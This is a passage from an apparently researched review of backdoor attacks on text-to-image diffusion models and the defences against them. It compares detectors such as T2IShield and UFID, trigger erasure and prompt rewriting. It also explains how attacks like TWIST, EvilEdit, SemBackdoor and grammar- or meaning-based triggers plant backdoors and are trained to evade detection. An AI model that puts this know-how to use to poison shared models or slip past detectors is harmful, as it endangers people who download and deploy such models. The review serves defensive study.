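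On an RTX 4090 graphics card, FTT's calculations took only 9.4 milliseconds per prompt and CDA's took 11.7. However, the maps are complete only after the model has generated the picture, which took 14 seconds on an older RTX 3080. T2IShield can therefore withhold a picture, but it doesn't save the computation needed to generate it. It also needs access to the model's internals, which users of an online service don't have.

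### Does assimilation occur in other attacks?

Both attacks in the original test usually replace the whole picture. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, examined a backdoor made with textual inversion, in which "beautiful car" produces a chow chow dog. They found no assimilation, because each word's map still covered the right part of the picture. *PEPPER* (2025) reports that assimilation is also absent in EvilEdit and concludes that T2IShield is ineffective against both EvilEdit and the textual inversion attack.

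Later test results on this are mixed. In *BlackMirror*, T2IShield's precision was 88.6% for VillanDiffusion and 74.2% for an encoder that replaces the whole prompt, but only 42.9% for EvilEdit. For BadT2I it was 73.3% with object targets, 28.6% with patches and 11.1% with styles. Most of these results fit the idea that assimilation requires a completely new picture. But the three lowest figures may each be based on only seven or nine flagged prompts, since they match 3/7, 2/7 and 1/9.

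*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* reports much better results for T2IShield on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. T2IShield classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly for EvilEdit and 85.5% for the poisoned encoder, so EvilEdit, supposedly undetectable, was about as easy to detect as the poisoned encoder. Accuracy was 84.8% for BadT2I and 81.3% for MasqLoRA, which hides a backdoor in a LoRA. It was lowest, at 73.3%, for STEBA, a method for planting backdoors with less computation.

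The results may conflict because the teams used different statistics and trained them differently. A classifier like CDA, trained on examples of EvilEdit, could learn to detect some other trace in the maps even if assimilation is absent. FTT cannot do this because it measures only how much the maps differ. The good results are therefore weak evidence that assimilation is common to these attacks.

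### Finding the trigger and erasing it

After T2IShield flags a prompt, it searches for the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt. It generates a picture from the first half and compares it with the original picture. If the two are similar enough, the search continues in that half. Otherwise it tries the second half, and if neither half gives a similar picture, it dismisses the prompt as a false alarm. An eight-token prompt takes three rounds and three to six new pictures.

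The procedure worked best when CLIP measured similarity and the threshold was 0.85. On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 harmless prompts, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 86%. It took 39 seconds per prompt on the RTX 3080, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues use it only on prompts that FTT or CDA has already flagged.

The search relies on the trigger alone being enough to reproduce the picture, but part of a harmless prompt may be enough too. With "a portrait of a cat, highly detailed", the half containing "cat" may give nearly the same picture, and the search could wrongly name "cat" as the trigger. The search could also miss a trigger phrase such as "beautiful cat", because cutting between the words destroys it. In the original tests, the search continued down to a single token.

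Even so, the search did fairly well with longer triggers in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics*, where success required identifying every token of the trigger. It succeeded for 89.2% of prompts with a special-character trigger, 86.8% with a single token, 81.3% with several tokens and 73.8% with a sentence. A search that always ends at one token couldn't identify a whole sentence, so the team presumably let it stop earlier.

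T2IShield removes a detected trigger by using concept-editing methods to give it the meaning of an empty prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared two of these methods, UCE, which edits the key and value matrices, and ReFACT, which edits a layer of the text encoder, using 16 triggers and 100 prompts for each. To check whether the original subject came back, they used CLIP to compare the repaired model's pictures with pictures from the same prompts without the trigger.

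| | Attack success rate | Similarity to the untriggered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 97% | 0.52 |
| After UCE | 20% | 0.53 |
| After ReFACT | 1% | 0.85 |

UCE stopped all eight lookalike characters from producing their targets, but the replacement images were poor. It had no effect on three of VillanDiffusion's triggers, "coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty". Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that UCE struggles because most triggers are meaningless tokens, which are harder to edit in cross-attention than in the encoder. This doesn't explain the failures on "coffee" and "kitty", which are ordinary words.

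For the poisoned encoder, a more likely explanation is that UCE edits the model too late. By the time the embedding reaches the key and value matrices, the trigger has already changed the vectors at other positions, and erasing the trigger's own vector doesn't restore the information lost from the other words. ReFACT acts inside the encoder, before that information is lost.

The 1% figure applies only to triggers that the defender already knows. Any trigger that the detector or the search misses stays in the model. The test also used only prompts with triggers, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model can still generate a picture of coffee when a user wants one. If "coffee" now has the meaning of an empty prompt, the model may fail to do so, which is more harmful than erasing a Cyrillic letter from a model that people use in English.

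### Pictures that stay alike when the prompt changes

A company that hosts another developer's image generator online may have no access to its attention maps. The detector in *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) needs only the prompts and the generated images. It assumes that when a prompt contains a trigger, changing the other words varies the images less than it would for a harmless prompt.

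UFID makes four copies of the prompt and adds a random, unrelated phrase to each, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". It generates pictures from the original and the copies, turns each picture into a vector with CLIP, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. The pictures form a graph in which every two are connected by a line, and the line's weight is their similarity. If s_mn is the similarity of pictures m and n, and there are N pictures, the density of the graph is

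density = Σ s_mn / (N(N − 1)),  summed over all pairs with m < n

The density is half the average similarity, because the formula divides the sum of the similarities by twice the number of pairs. Five pictures make ten pairs, so if every pair has a similarity of 0.9, the density is 9/20 = 0.45. With a similarity of 0.6, it is 0.30. UFID flags the prompt if the density exceeds a threshold.

UFID sets its threshold using 20 prompts known to be clean. It generates one picture per prompt and calculates each picture's average similarity to the other 19. The highest average becomes the threshold, presumably after halving to match the density. These pictures show 20 different subjects, whereas the detector later compares pictures from variants of a single prompt. A long, detailed prompt may produce much the same picture regardless of which two words are added, so it could trigger a false alarm in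 a clean model.

Guan and colleagues support their assumption with a mathematical argument about generators that start from noise and take no prompt. They assume that clean pictures vary more than backdoored ones by a certain margin, then show that disturbing the noise shrinks this difference but doesn't eliminate it. The argument therefore doesn't establish that triggered prompts give less varied pictures, and the evidence for UFID on text prompts comes from the experiments.

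These used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from a collection of celebrity faces and a collection of Pokémon. The results below are AUC values, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Faces | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Poisoned encoder, whole prompt | 0.90 | 0.91 |
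| Poisoned encoder, attribute | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Personalization | 0.82 | 0.81 |

UFID did best against VillanDiffusion, whose trigger always produces the same image, and worse against attacks whose target could appear in different forms. If the face-caption test contained equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts, UFID's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 8% of harmless prompts for VillanDiffusion and 23% for personalization. The results also depended on the encoder used to measure image similarity. Replacing CLIP with an encoder trained on ImageNet lowered the AUC for VillanDiffusion on Pokémon captions from 0.94 to 0.64.

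Each query requires five pictures instead of one. Guan and colleagues say this adds little time because a graphics processor can generate several pictures together, but a busy service would still need roughly five times the computing power. Using fewer than four copies made detection less reliable.

An attacker could try to evade UFID by training the model so that the trigger produces a mix of target and ordinary pictures. Guan and colleagues tested this on a generator that takes no prompts. Detection got worse as the share of ordinary pictures grew, but the backdoor soon stopped working.

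### When only part of the picture changes

BadT2I can turn a motorbike into a bicycle while the rest of the scene remains free to vary. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID can barely distinguish such pictures from harmless ones, so they added a second score, which rises when the picture matches the prompt poorly, as measured by CLIP. With it, the AUC was 0.94 for BadT2I's object targets, 0.90 for patches and 0.86 for styles, with only 100 prompts for each type.

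*BlackMirror* casts doubt on that remedy. It measured the same match between prompt and picture for several attacks, and for BadT2I and EvilEdit the scores of harmless and triggered prompts largely overlapped. The overlap is unsurprising, since a picture of a bicycle on a street still matches most of a prompt about a motorbike on a street. The paper concludes that UFID, in its basic form, works only when the backdoor always produces the same picture.

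UFID also did much worse in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* than in its own study. Its AUC was 0.71 for BadT2I, 0.68 for MasqLoRA, 0.62 for EvilEdit and for the poisoned encoder, and 0.52 for STEBA. With a poisoned encoder in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the AUC was 0.40, so triggered prompts tended to give more varied pictures than harmless ones.

The low score for the poisoned encoder is the most surprising, because UFID's own study reported about 0.90 for the same type of attack. The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap. The later test used DiffusionDB, where many prompts are long lists of details, and adding a phrase to a long prompt probably changes the picture less than adding one to a short caption. The assumption about fixed pictures can't explain why UFID did better against BadT2I than against the poisoned encoder, which usually changes more of the picture. The later study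 also presents a rival detector, so its authors had less reason to tune UFID's settings.

### Rewriting every prompt

Chew and colleagues don't try to recognise triggered prompts. Their defence changes every prompt slightly and relies on the trigger being more fragile than the prompt's meaning. It has up to three stages:

- A table replaces lookalike characters with ordinary Latin letters.
- The program swaps some words for synonyms or translates them, so that "white cat" may become "white gato".
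- It deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random, which can turn "beautiful car" into "beautful car".

Chew and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three attacks and two triggers per attack. They measured FID on 3,000 harmless captions of celebrities' faces.

| Attack | Trigger | Success without defence | Success with defence | FID without defence | FID with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
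| Poisoned encoder | Either of two lookalikes for "o" | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |
| Textual inversion | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| Textual inversion | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |

The defence works against the poisoned encoder because replacing the foreign letter removes the trigger. The textual inversion attack moves the embedding of "beautiful car" close to that of "chow chow" but leaves "beautiful automobile" near its original position, so a small change in wording is enough to avoid the backdoor.

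VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder clean, so a misspelled or reworded trigger may have an embedding close enough to the original's to set off the backdoor. This would explain why more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, and agrees with the results for partial triggers in *TokenScanner*. The defence therefore works best against triggers that depend on exact spelling. Chew and colleagues didn't test it against BadT2I or against EvilEdit, whose trigger probably has synonyms that also work.

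The method raises no false alarms because it never labels a prompt, but it can damage harmless prompts. A synonym may differ slightly in meaning, and a translated word helps only if the encoder can handle the other language. Chew and colleagues take the improved FID in every row of the table as a sign that the prompts kept enough of their meaning, but this is poor evidence because FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt.

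*Trigger without Trace* (2025) measured that match with CLIP and BLIP, found severe losses on harmless prompts, and called the defence impractical because of them. Its test applied lookalike replacement, synonyms and random letter changes one after another, and was set to change every word. For the poisoned encoder, Chew and colleagues had changed only half the words and allowed only smaller shifts in meaning, so the damage in their own test was probably less.

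After this heavy rewriting, the poisoned encoder succeeded 0% of the time and VillanDiffusion 28%. Both figures match those of Chew and colleagues, so the later authors may have copied them instead of repeating the tests. The later authors' attack, which is triggered by a sentence's grammar, still succeeded 35% of the time.

Chew and colleagues also chose different settings for different attacks, and for each of VillanDiffusion's two triggers. A defender who doesn't know which backdoor a model contains can't do this. The researchers believe that one group of settings could work for all the attacks, but they left the search for it to future work.

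Rewriting the prompt also leaves the backdoor in the model and doesn't warn the operator when someone types a trigger. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* criticises the method because it can't identify triggered prompts. An operator who relied on it could unknowingly keep using and sharing a poisoned model.

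## 2025: edits to one layer of the text encoder, and success rates that disagree

*T2IShield* reports that editing the text encoder with ReFACT to erase known triggers restored the original subject far better than editing cross-attention with UCE. Attackers can also benefit from editing the text encoder. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) planted backdoors by changing a single matrix in the text encoder and reported an average success rate of 91%. It measured 12.75% for EvilEdit, which changes cross-attention, although Wang and colleagues had reported 100% for the same attack.

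### A layer that works like a lookup table

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x has 12 layers, each with two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. The MLP uses one matrix to expand the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and uses a second matrix to compress them back to 768. The layer then adds the result to the position's vector.

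Research on language models suggests that this second matrix works as a memory. On this account, the 3,072 numbers are a key that represents what was detected at that position, such as the word "dog", and the matrix turns the key into a value that adds information associated with dogs. These keys and values are separate from those in cross-attention. ROME, a tool for rewriting facts in language models, changes the matrix so that one chosen key produces a new value.

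Arad, Orgad and Belinkov brought this idea to image generators in 2024 with ReFACT, which was meant to correct or update the facts a generator has learned. Two of them had earlier built TIME, which edits cross-attention. According to *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks* (Chai, Hou and colleagues, 2026), ReFACT assumes that the encoder stores factual associations in its MLPs and not in its attention weights.

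### The edit to the seventh layer

TWIST adds a rank-one matrix to the second MLP matrix, W, of the encoder's seventh layer:

W\* = W + uvᵀ

For any key k, the edited matrix gives

W\*k = Wk + (v · k) u

The vector v determines which keys set off the change, and u is what the change adds. (The algorithm in the paper swaps the two letters.)

To find v, the attacker puts the trigger into about ten short phrases, such as "realistic painting of dog", averages the resulting keys and scales the average to length 1. Suppose keys have two entries instead of 3,072, and "dog" has the key (3, 1) in one phrase and (3, −1) in another. The average is (3, 0), so v = (1, 0). Both keys have an overlap of 3 with v, so the edit shifts "dog" equally in both phrases. An unrelated word with the key (0, 2) has no overlap with v and isn't shifted. If the attacker had used only the first phrase to find v, "dog" in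 the second phrase would get 80% of the shift it gets in the first, and the unrelated word would get 20%.

To find u, the attacker looks for a vector δ that makes the encoder's final output for the trigger match a clean encoder's output for the target. Simply copying the target's value from the seventh layer might not achieve this, because five more layers process the result. The search minimises

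average over phrases ‖E(phrase with trigger) − T(target)‖² + λ × size of the change

where E is the edited encoder, T is the clean one and λ is 0.1. Dividing δ by the trigger's overlap with v gives u, so that the trigger receives exactly δ. Raising λ hardly affected the success rate but reduced the changes to ordinary pictures.

The algorithm in the paper replaces the matching term with a softmax of the negative distances and stops when the average probability exceeds 0.99. Taken literally, this can't work, because if the softmax runs over ten phrases, the probabilities add up to 1 and so always average 0.1, however close the embeddings are. The actual program presumably compares the target with alternatives that the paper doesn't mention.

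Li and colleagues call the method training-free, although its search takes up to 100 optimization steps. These steps adjust only δ, and the method then changes the weights once. It needs no dataset. It took 25 seconds on an A6000, a workstation graphics card, and used about 4 GB of memory, which many gaming cards also have.

The edited matrix has 768 × 3,072 = 2,359,296 entries, matching the 2.36 million parameters the paper reports. That is about an eighth as many as EvilEdit changes and 1.9% of the text encoder. As with EvilEdit, anyone who has the original weights could find the change by subtracting them from the edited weights.

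Li and colleagues tried layers 3 to 11 with four pairs of triggers and targets. The seventh layer worked best, and success was much lower near either end of the range. They call the seventh layer a bottleneck and argue that the later middle layers hold the most abstract features. The low success in the last few layers has a simpler explanation. The MLP mainly changes the trigger's own position, and only the self-attention in later layers can carry that change to the end marker and the padding, so an edit in the final layer would leave those positions describing a dog.

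### Nearly level with the poisoned encoder of 2022

Li and colleagues compared four attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They wrote 50 short templates with GPT-4o, generated ten images from each and used an image classifier to check each image for the target.

| Trigger and target | TWIST | Poisoned encoder | Personalization | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 93.0% | 87.4% | 97.2% | 2.2% |
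| Car to cow | 89.2% | 89.2% | 36.0% | 2.8% |
| Elephant to zebra | 97.2% | 96.8% | 87.0% | 25.4% |
| Cake to pizza | 84.6% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 20.6% |
| Average | 91.0% | 90.35% | 74.6% | 12.75% |

The "78% improvement" in the abstract is TWIST's lead over EvilEdit in percentage points. TWIST leads the poisoned encoder of Struppek and colleagues by less than one point. Its more important advantages over that attack are that it needs no captions and changes one matrix instead of the whole encoder.

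FID on MS-COCO captions rose only from 23.80 to 24.17, averaged over the edits. But with "dog" as the trigger, the model draws a cat for nearly every dog. This barely changes FID, even though MS-COCO contains plenty of dogs, but a user would notice it the first time they asked for a dog. These main tests therefore replace a common concept more than they hide a behaviour. TWIST also works with rarer triggers, such as the accented letter ô, which succeeded 95.4% of the time, and sample images show an asterisk working too. With five backdoors in one encoder, the success rate was 91.6%.

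The backdoor usually still worked when Li and colleagues added LoRAs downloaded from Civitai, a site for sharing models. With five LoRAs unrelated to dogs, "dog" still produced a cat 88% of the time on average. With five LoRAs for drawing dogs, the average fell to 64%, but individual results ranged from 0% to 97.4%. The poisoned encoder's averages were lower, at 81% and 50%.

They also claim that TWIST evades T2IShield because it doesn't alter the attention mechanism. They didn't test this, and the argument is weak because T2IShield caught most of the poisoned encoder's triggered prompts, and that encoder doesn't alter cross-attention either. TWIST might still evade detection because it replaces only one object.

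### From 100% to 12.75%

Four teams have now measured EvilEdit's success rate with an image classifier. One of these measurements comes from *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs nine attacks on image generators under the same conditions.

| Team | Trigger and target | Prompts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | "Beautiful cat" to zebra | One short template | 100% |
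| Guo and colleagues | "Cat" to zebra | 100 varied prompts | 82.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | "Beautiful dog" to cat | MS-COCO captions | 37.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Four everyday nouns | 50 short templates | 12.75% |

These figures are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, except those from Guo and colleagues, who seem to have used version 2.1. On version 1.5, Li and colleagues found that EvilEdit succeeded in turning dogs into cats 2.2% of the time in their main test and 0% in a further comparison. Every success rate in the further comparison is a whole percentage, so they probably used fewer images there, and the two results are compatible.

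Most of the gap can't be due to the classifier. In Li's test, the same classifier found cats in 93% of TWIST's images, so it evidently recognises them. But it gives each picture only one label, so it can miss a cat in a picture that contains several things. When Lin and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each image contained a cat, EvilEdit's success rate rose from 37.1% to 61.1%. The poisoned encoder's rate rose only from 95.4% to 96.8%, probably because its pictures show little besides the cat. The GPT-4o test also has a weakness, because it counts a picture with both a dog and a cat as a success.

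The choice of trigger and target doesn't explain the disagreement either. Zebras seem to be easier targets, and EvilEdit's highest success rate in Li's test was 25.4%, for turning elephants into zebras. But Guo and colleagues got 82.0% with the same target and a different one-word trigger.

The prompts are a more promising explanation, because EvilEdit shifts the trigger less when different words come before it. If the trigger's embedding in the new prompt has the same length as the one the attacker used, the fraction of the shift it gets is almost exactly the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so a cosine of 0.9 gives about 90% of the shift. TWIST averages the trigger's representation over several phrases, and its success rate stayed above 96% with each of the five sets of phrases Li and colleagues used.

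Context probably explains why EvilEdit does worse on varied prompts than on a single template, but it doesn't fit the lowest result, Li's. Li's templates are all short and resemble the original one, and "a photo of" is among them. Guo's prompts were more varied, yet EvilEdit did far better on them. Wang and colleagues had also found that the edit moved "cat" close to the target in 80 short templates. If context were responsible, the edit would have to work with "a photo of" and fail with "an image of". That seems unlikely, though the totals can't rule it out because each template accounts for only 2% of the images. Comparing the trigger's embeddings across the 50 templates would test this directly without generating images, but none of the four teams reports such a comparison.

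Li and colleagues blame the "instability of matrix computations" and don't investigate further. EvilEdit's results could also depend on details its paper doesn't specify, such as which token positions supply the embeddings. If an attacker alters only the trigger's own token position, the end marker and padding may still encode a dog. But this can't fully explain the results, because Guo and colleagues left padding out of their edits and still reached high success rates.

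Some of the comparisons in *TWIST* may also have gone wrong. Li and colleagues report a 0% success rate for the poisoned encoder on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Lin and colleagues got 83.7% for the same attack on version 2.0, which uses the same text encoder, although they had GPT-4o judge the images. The 12.75% therefore probably reflects how one team ran EvilEdit more than how well the method works. The 100% comes from one easy prompt, so the best available estimate for varied prompts is 37% to 82%.

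### How much of the prompt survives

Lin and colleagues also measured whether a triggered picture still shows the rest of the prompt. They used GPT-4o to list the other things a caption mentions, such as the beach in "three black dogs running on the beach", and to check whether each appears in the picture. The preservation rate is the share that appears. In all these tests, the attack was meant to turn a dog into a cat.

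| Attack | Success, classifier | Success, GPT-4o | Rest of prompt preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder | 95.4% | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Personalization, textual inversion | 76.3% | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Personalization, retrained denoiser | 43.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% | 82.2% |

The attacks that produce the cat most reliably also lose most of the scene. The poisoned encoder has a low preservation rate by design, because its target was the complete prompt "A photo of a cat". By success rate alone, it would rank far above EvilEdit, but someone who asks for a dog on a beach is more likely to accept a cat if the beach is still there. The BadT2I figures in AlphaNeural's table match this benchmark's exactly, so they are not independent confirmation.

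The benchmark also tests Chew and colleagues' prompt rewriting on EvilEdit and BadT2I, which they hadn't tried. Lin and colleagues used only the part that swaps words for synonyms. It reduced EvilEdit's success from 61.1% to 45.0%, which suggests that many phrases close to the trigger also set off the backdoor. BadT2I's success unexpectedly rose from 40.3% to 83.3%, which Lin and colleagues don't explain. Its trigger was an invisible character, which a synonym table would leave in place, and replacing "dog" with a less common word may have made the backdoor's target, a cat, more likely to appear.

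### A man feeding a zebra

A backdoored model should preserve both the other objects in a prompt and the way everything in the scene fits together. Guo and colleagues used EvilEdit to replace cats with zebras, then tested the prompt "a man feeds a cat". In their sample images, the zebra appeared, but parts of the scene no longer made sense. They attribute this to EvilEdit treating "cat" as an isolated concept, although the scene also involves what a cat eats and how people handle it. The questions in *BackdoorDM* cover objects and their descriptions, so they would largely miss this fault.

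REDEditing, an attack released in April 2025, edits related ideas along with the trigger. A language model, DeepSeek, suggests up to 20 pairs of matching attributes. For example, an edit that maps cats to zebras also maps "cats eat fish" to "zebras eat grass". CLIP's text encoder then helps select the pairs that matter for a picture. The method enters them all into the same kind of formula that UCE uses. It also puts the target, zebras in this example, on the preserve list so that ordinary prompts for zebras keep working.

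Two further steps adjust the calculation. One rescales the preserve term, because concepts with different numbers of tokens would otherwise count unequally. The other is meant to push the trigger's output further from its old value, so that less of the cat remains. Guo and colleagues added the steps to EvilEdit one at a time:

| Version | Success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 82.0% | 45.48 |
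| With matching attributes | 86.6% | 33.29 |
| With rescaling as well | 88.1% | 30.77 |
| Complete REDEditing | 91.3% | 25.34 |

The attributes account for about half of the gain in success and more than half of the improvement in FID. But neither measure tests whether the man is feeding the zebra believably, because the classifier only checks for a zebra and FID is calculated using prompts without the trigger. REDEditing also scored higher on CLIP similarity between triggered images and the full target prompts, at 29.62 against 23.02. However, CLIP is poor at measuring relations between objects, so the evidence for more natural scenes is mostly a handful of pictures.

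Guo and colleagues also say that FID differs by less than 1.3% between the clean and the backdoored model. But in their table, the clean model's FID is 19.47 and the backdoored model's is 30% higher. REDEditing does less damage than their version of EvilEdit, but its side effects are not negligible.

### Editing cross-attention or the encoder

Chai and colleagues built two attacks meant to make Stable Diffusion draw a teddy bear. AttnBackdoor trains the key and value matrices in cross-attention on a few photographs of the target, and SemBackdoor edits an MLP matrix in the text encoder, much as TWIST does.

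| | AttnBackdoor | SemBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Part changed | Cross-attention | Text encoder |
| Success | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| FID | 38.48 | 28.64 |
| LPIPS | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Time | 258 seconds | 133 seconds |
| Parameters | 57 million | 2.3 million |

The paper describes these as about 5% of the parameters for AttnBackdoor and 0.3% of the encoder for SemBackdoor, but those percentages don't match the parameter counts in the table. SemBackdoor's 2.3 million parameters are 1.9% of the encoder's 123 million. The 0.3% is roughly right only as a share of the denoiser, which SemBackdoor doesn't modify. AttnBackdoor's 57 million parameters are 6.6% of the denoiser and about three times the 19.2 million in the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.x.

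SemBackdoor takes the key k at the last token of the trigger prompt and changes the MLP matrix so that k produces the target's value. Any other key x receives this share of the shift:

kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k

The matrix C records how keys vary in ordinary text. Chai and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Using C makes the edit rely less on features that many words share. Suppose C = diag(4, 1), so the first entry of a key varies more in ordinary text, and the trigger's key is (2, 1). A word with the key (2, 0) then gets 50% of the trigger's shift, compared with 80% without C. This protection covers text in general, so the attacker doesn't need a list of words to protect like EvilEdit's whitelist.

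SemBackdoor and TWIST disagree about the best layer to edit. SemBackdoor succeeded about 98% of the time in layers 0 to 5, 93% in layers 6 to 8 and 89% in layers 9 to 11. The decline in the later layers agrees with TWIST's results, but the high success rate in the early layers does not. Since SemBackdoor worked in every group, the seventh layer is probably a good setting for TWIST rather than a bottleneck in CLIP itself.

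AttnBackdoor shows how easily ordinary words in a trigger can activate a backdoor on their own. Its trigger is a phrase such as "[V] apple", and when the model was trained only on photographs of the target, 85.3% of images for plain "apple" prompts also showed the target. Adding an equal number of real apple pictures reduced this to 11.2%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 94.2% to 91.0%. Even a rate of 11.2% would reveal the backdoor fairly soon. Chai and colleagues report no such rate for SemBackdoor, which could have the same problem because the last token of "[V] apple" is "apple".

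They report success rates for both attacks with four kinds of trigger. "[V] cat" worked best, at 93.0% for AttnBackdoor and 96.2% for SemBackdoor. The ordinary phrase "beautiful cat" reached 83.1% and 89.5%, the misspelling "cta" 90.1% and 88.1%, and the meaningless string "cfzxc" about 84% for both.

The side effects are hard to judge because the comparison gives no FID for the clean model. A textual inversion attack in the comparison hardly changed the pictures (LPIPS 0.006) and had an FID of 23.39. The clean model should therefore score about the same, which would put SemBackdoor roughly five points above it and AttnBackdoor roughly fifteen. But the poisoned encoder has an FID of 17.01 in the same table, so the figures may not all come from the same procedure.

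When Chai and colleagues trained LoRAs on the backdoored models, using 833 captioned Pokémon pictures for up to 7,000 steps, SemBackdoor's success rate fell faster than AttnBackdoor's. They attached each LoRA to the kind of matrix that held the backdoor, which is a harsh test for SemBackdoor because people who customise a generator often leave the text encoder alone. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of where the backdoor is stored, since AttnBackdoor learns the look of a particular object from photographs, while SemBackdoor only redirects words. EvilEdit would have been a fairer comparison because, like SemBackdoor, it edits without photographs, but Chai and colleagues didn't include it.

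## 2025–2026: triggers made of grammar, meaning or several parts

The 2024 defences work best when the trigger is a fixed piece of text. T2IShield searches the prompt for the token that activates the backdoor, prompt rewriting is meant to break the trigger's spelling, and UFID relies on the trigger still working when the words around it change. Two later attacks use a sentence's grammar or meaning as the trigger, so no single word activates them. Two others still use a word or character, but it works only with a matching denoiser or a particular subject in the prompt.

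### A sentence pattern

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, used a sequence of word classes as the trigger: determiner, noun, preposition, determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. "This cat in the yard chased after butterfly" and "The man in the suit walks toward office" both fit the pattern, and any sentence that does should produce the target, for example the Eiffel Tower at midnight. The paper has also appeared as *Trigger without Trace*. The same four researchers built T2IShield.

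They chose the pattern because it was the rarest in DiffusionDB that still gave readable sentences. GPT-4o wrote 1,100 examples, and they used 900 to train the text encoder with a teacher and a student, much as Struppek and colleagues had done. They made the harmless training prompts by swapping, adding or deleting words in the triggered sentences so that these no longer matched the pattern. The student was trained to encode these prompts as the clean encoder would, so it couldn't rely on subject matter to recognize the trigger.

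Training on near misses also makes the trigger fragile, which helps it evade UFID. When UFID adds a phrase to a triggered prompt, the prompt no longer matches the trigger pattern, so the pictures vary as they would for a harmless prompt. When the backdoor was trained without near misses, UFID caught every triggered prompt, and the backdoor also fired on harmless prompts.

T2IShield's FTT statistic still flagged nearly all triggered prompts when the attack relied on grammar alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a loss that penalises differences between the covariance matrices of the attention maps for triggered and harmless prompts. T2IShield's other statistic, CDA, also uses these matrices. With the added loss, FTT's detection rate fell to 3%. T2IShield evidently fails when an attacker trains the backdoor to evade it, whatever the trigger is.

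The table gives the share of prompts that each detector flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| | Attack success | FTT | CDA | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | – | 9.6% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Poisoned encoder | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| EvilEdit | 75.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Sentence pattern | 97.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.75% |

EvilEdit was almost as hard to detect, although nobody had trained it to evade detection. The UFID figure for the sentence pattern is doubtful, because the paper's appendix gives 14.5% for what seems to be the same model. Using that figure would lower the average evasion rate from over 98% to 94%. UFID would still be useless here, because it flags about as many prompts in a clean model.

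### Any sentence with the same meaning

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SemBD, an attack triggered by the scene a prompt describes. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied triggers in newer generators.) If the trigger scene is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, "The feline in the garden chased the butterfly" should work as well as "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly". The target in this example is an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

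SemBD changes the key and value matrices in cross-attention, as EvilEdit does, but trains them for 800 steps on eleven paraphrases. If c_tr is the embedding of a paraphrase, c_ta that of the target and c_f that of an incomplete fragment such as "the cat in the yard", each step reduces

‖W\*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + 0.5 × ‖W\*c_f − Wc_f‖²

for every key or value matrix W. The first term redirects the whole scene to the target, and the second keeps fragments of it harmless.

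New paraphrases also work because similar embeddings produce similar keys and values. If two embeddings differ by at most ε, their products with a matrix W differ by at most ε‖W‖. Chen and colleagues use this bound to explain why the trigger generalises, but it also applies to harmless prompts with nearby embeddings.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 new paraphrases from GPT-5 produced the target every time. Five combinations of trigger and target averaged 99.9% there and 99.6% on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger model. The detectors flagged few triggered prompts on version 1.5:

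| | FTT | CDA | UFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 11.4% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Poisoned encoder | 83.7% | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| EvilEdit | 35.2% | 10.8% | 37.0% |
| SemBD | 25.8% | 2.0% | 20.1% |

On an equal mix of harmless and triggered prompts, FTT classified 57% correctly, CDA 48.5% and UFID 39.5%, when guessing would give 50%.

The choice of target explains much of this. When Chen and colleagues used a target with a single object, FTT detected 100% of triggered prompts and CDA 98%. When the target contains an astronaut, a horse and a backpack, the prompt's words probably attach to different objects, so their attention maps stay different. Generating a completely new picture is therefore not enough to make the maps look alike if that picture contains several objects.

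The UFID result is harder to explain. A trigger that survives rewording should also survive an added phrase, so the pictures should look alike. Perhaps the random phrases moved the prompts too far from the trigger's meaning, but the study doesn't examine this.

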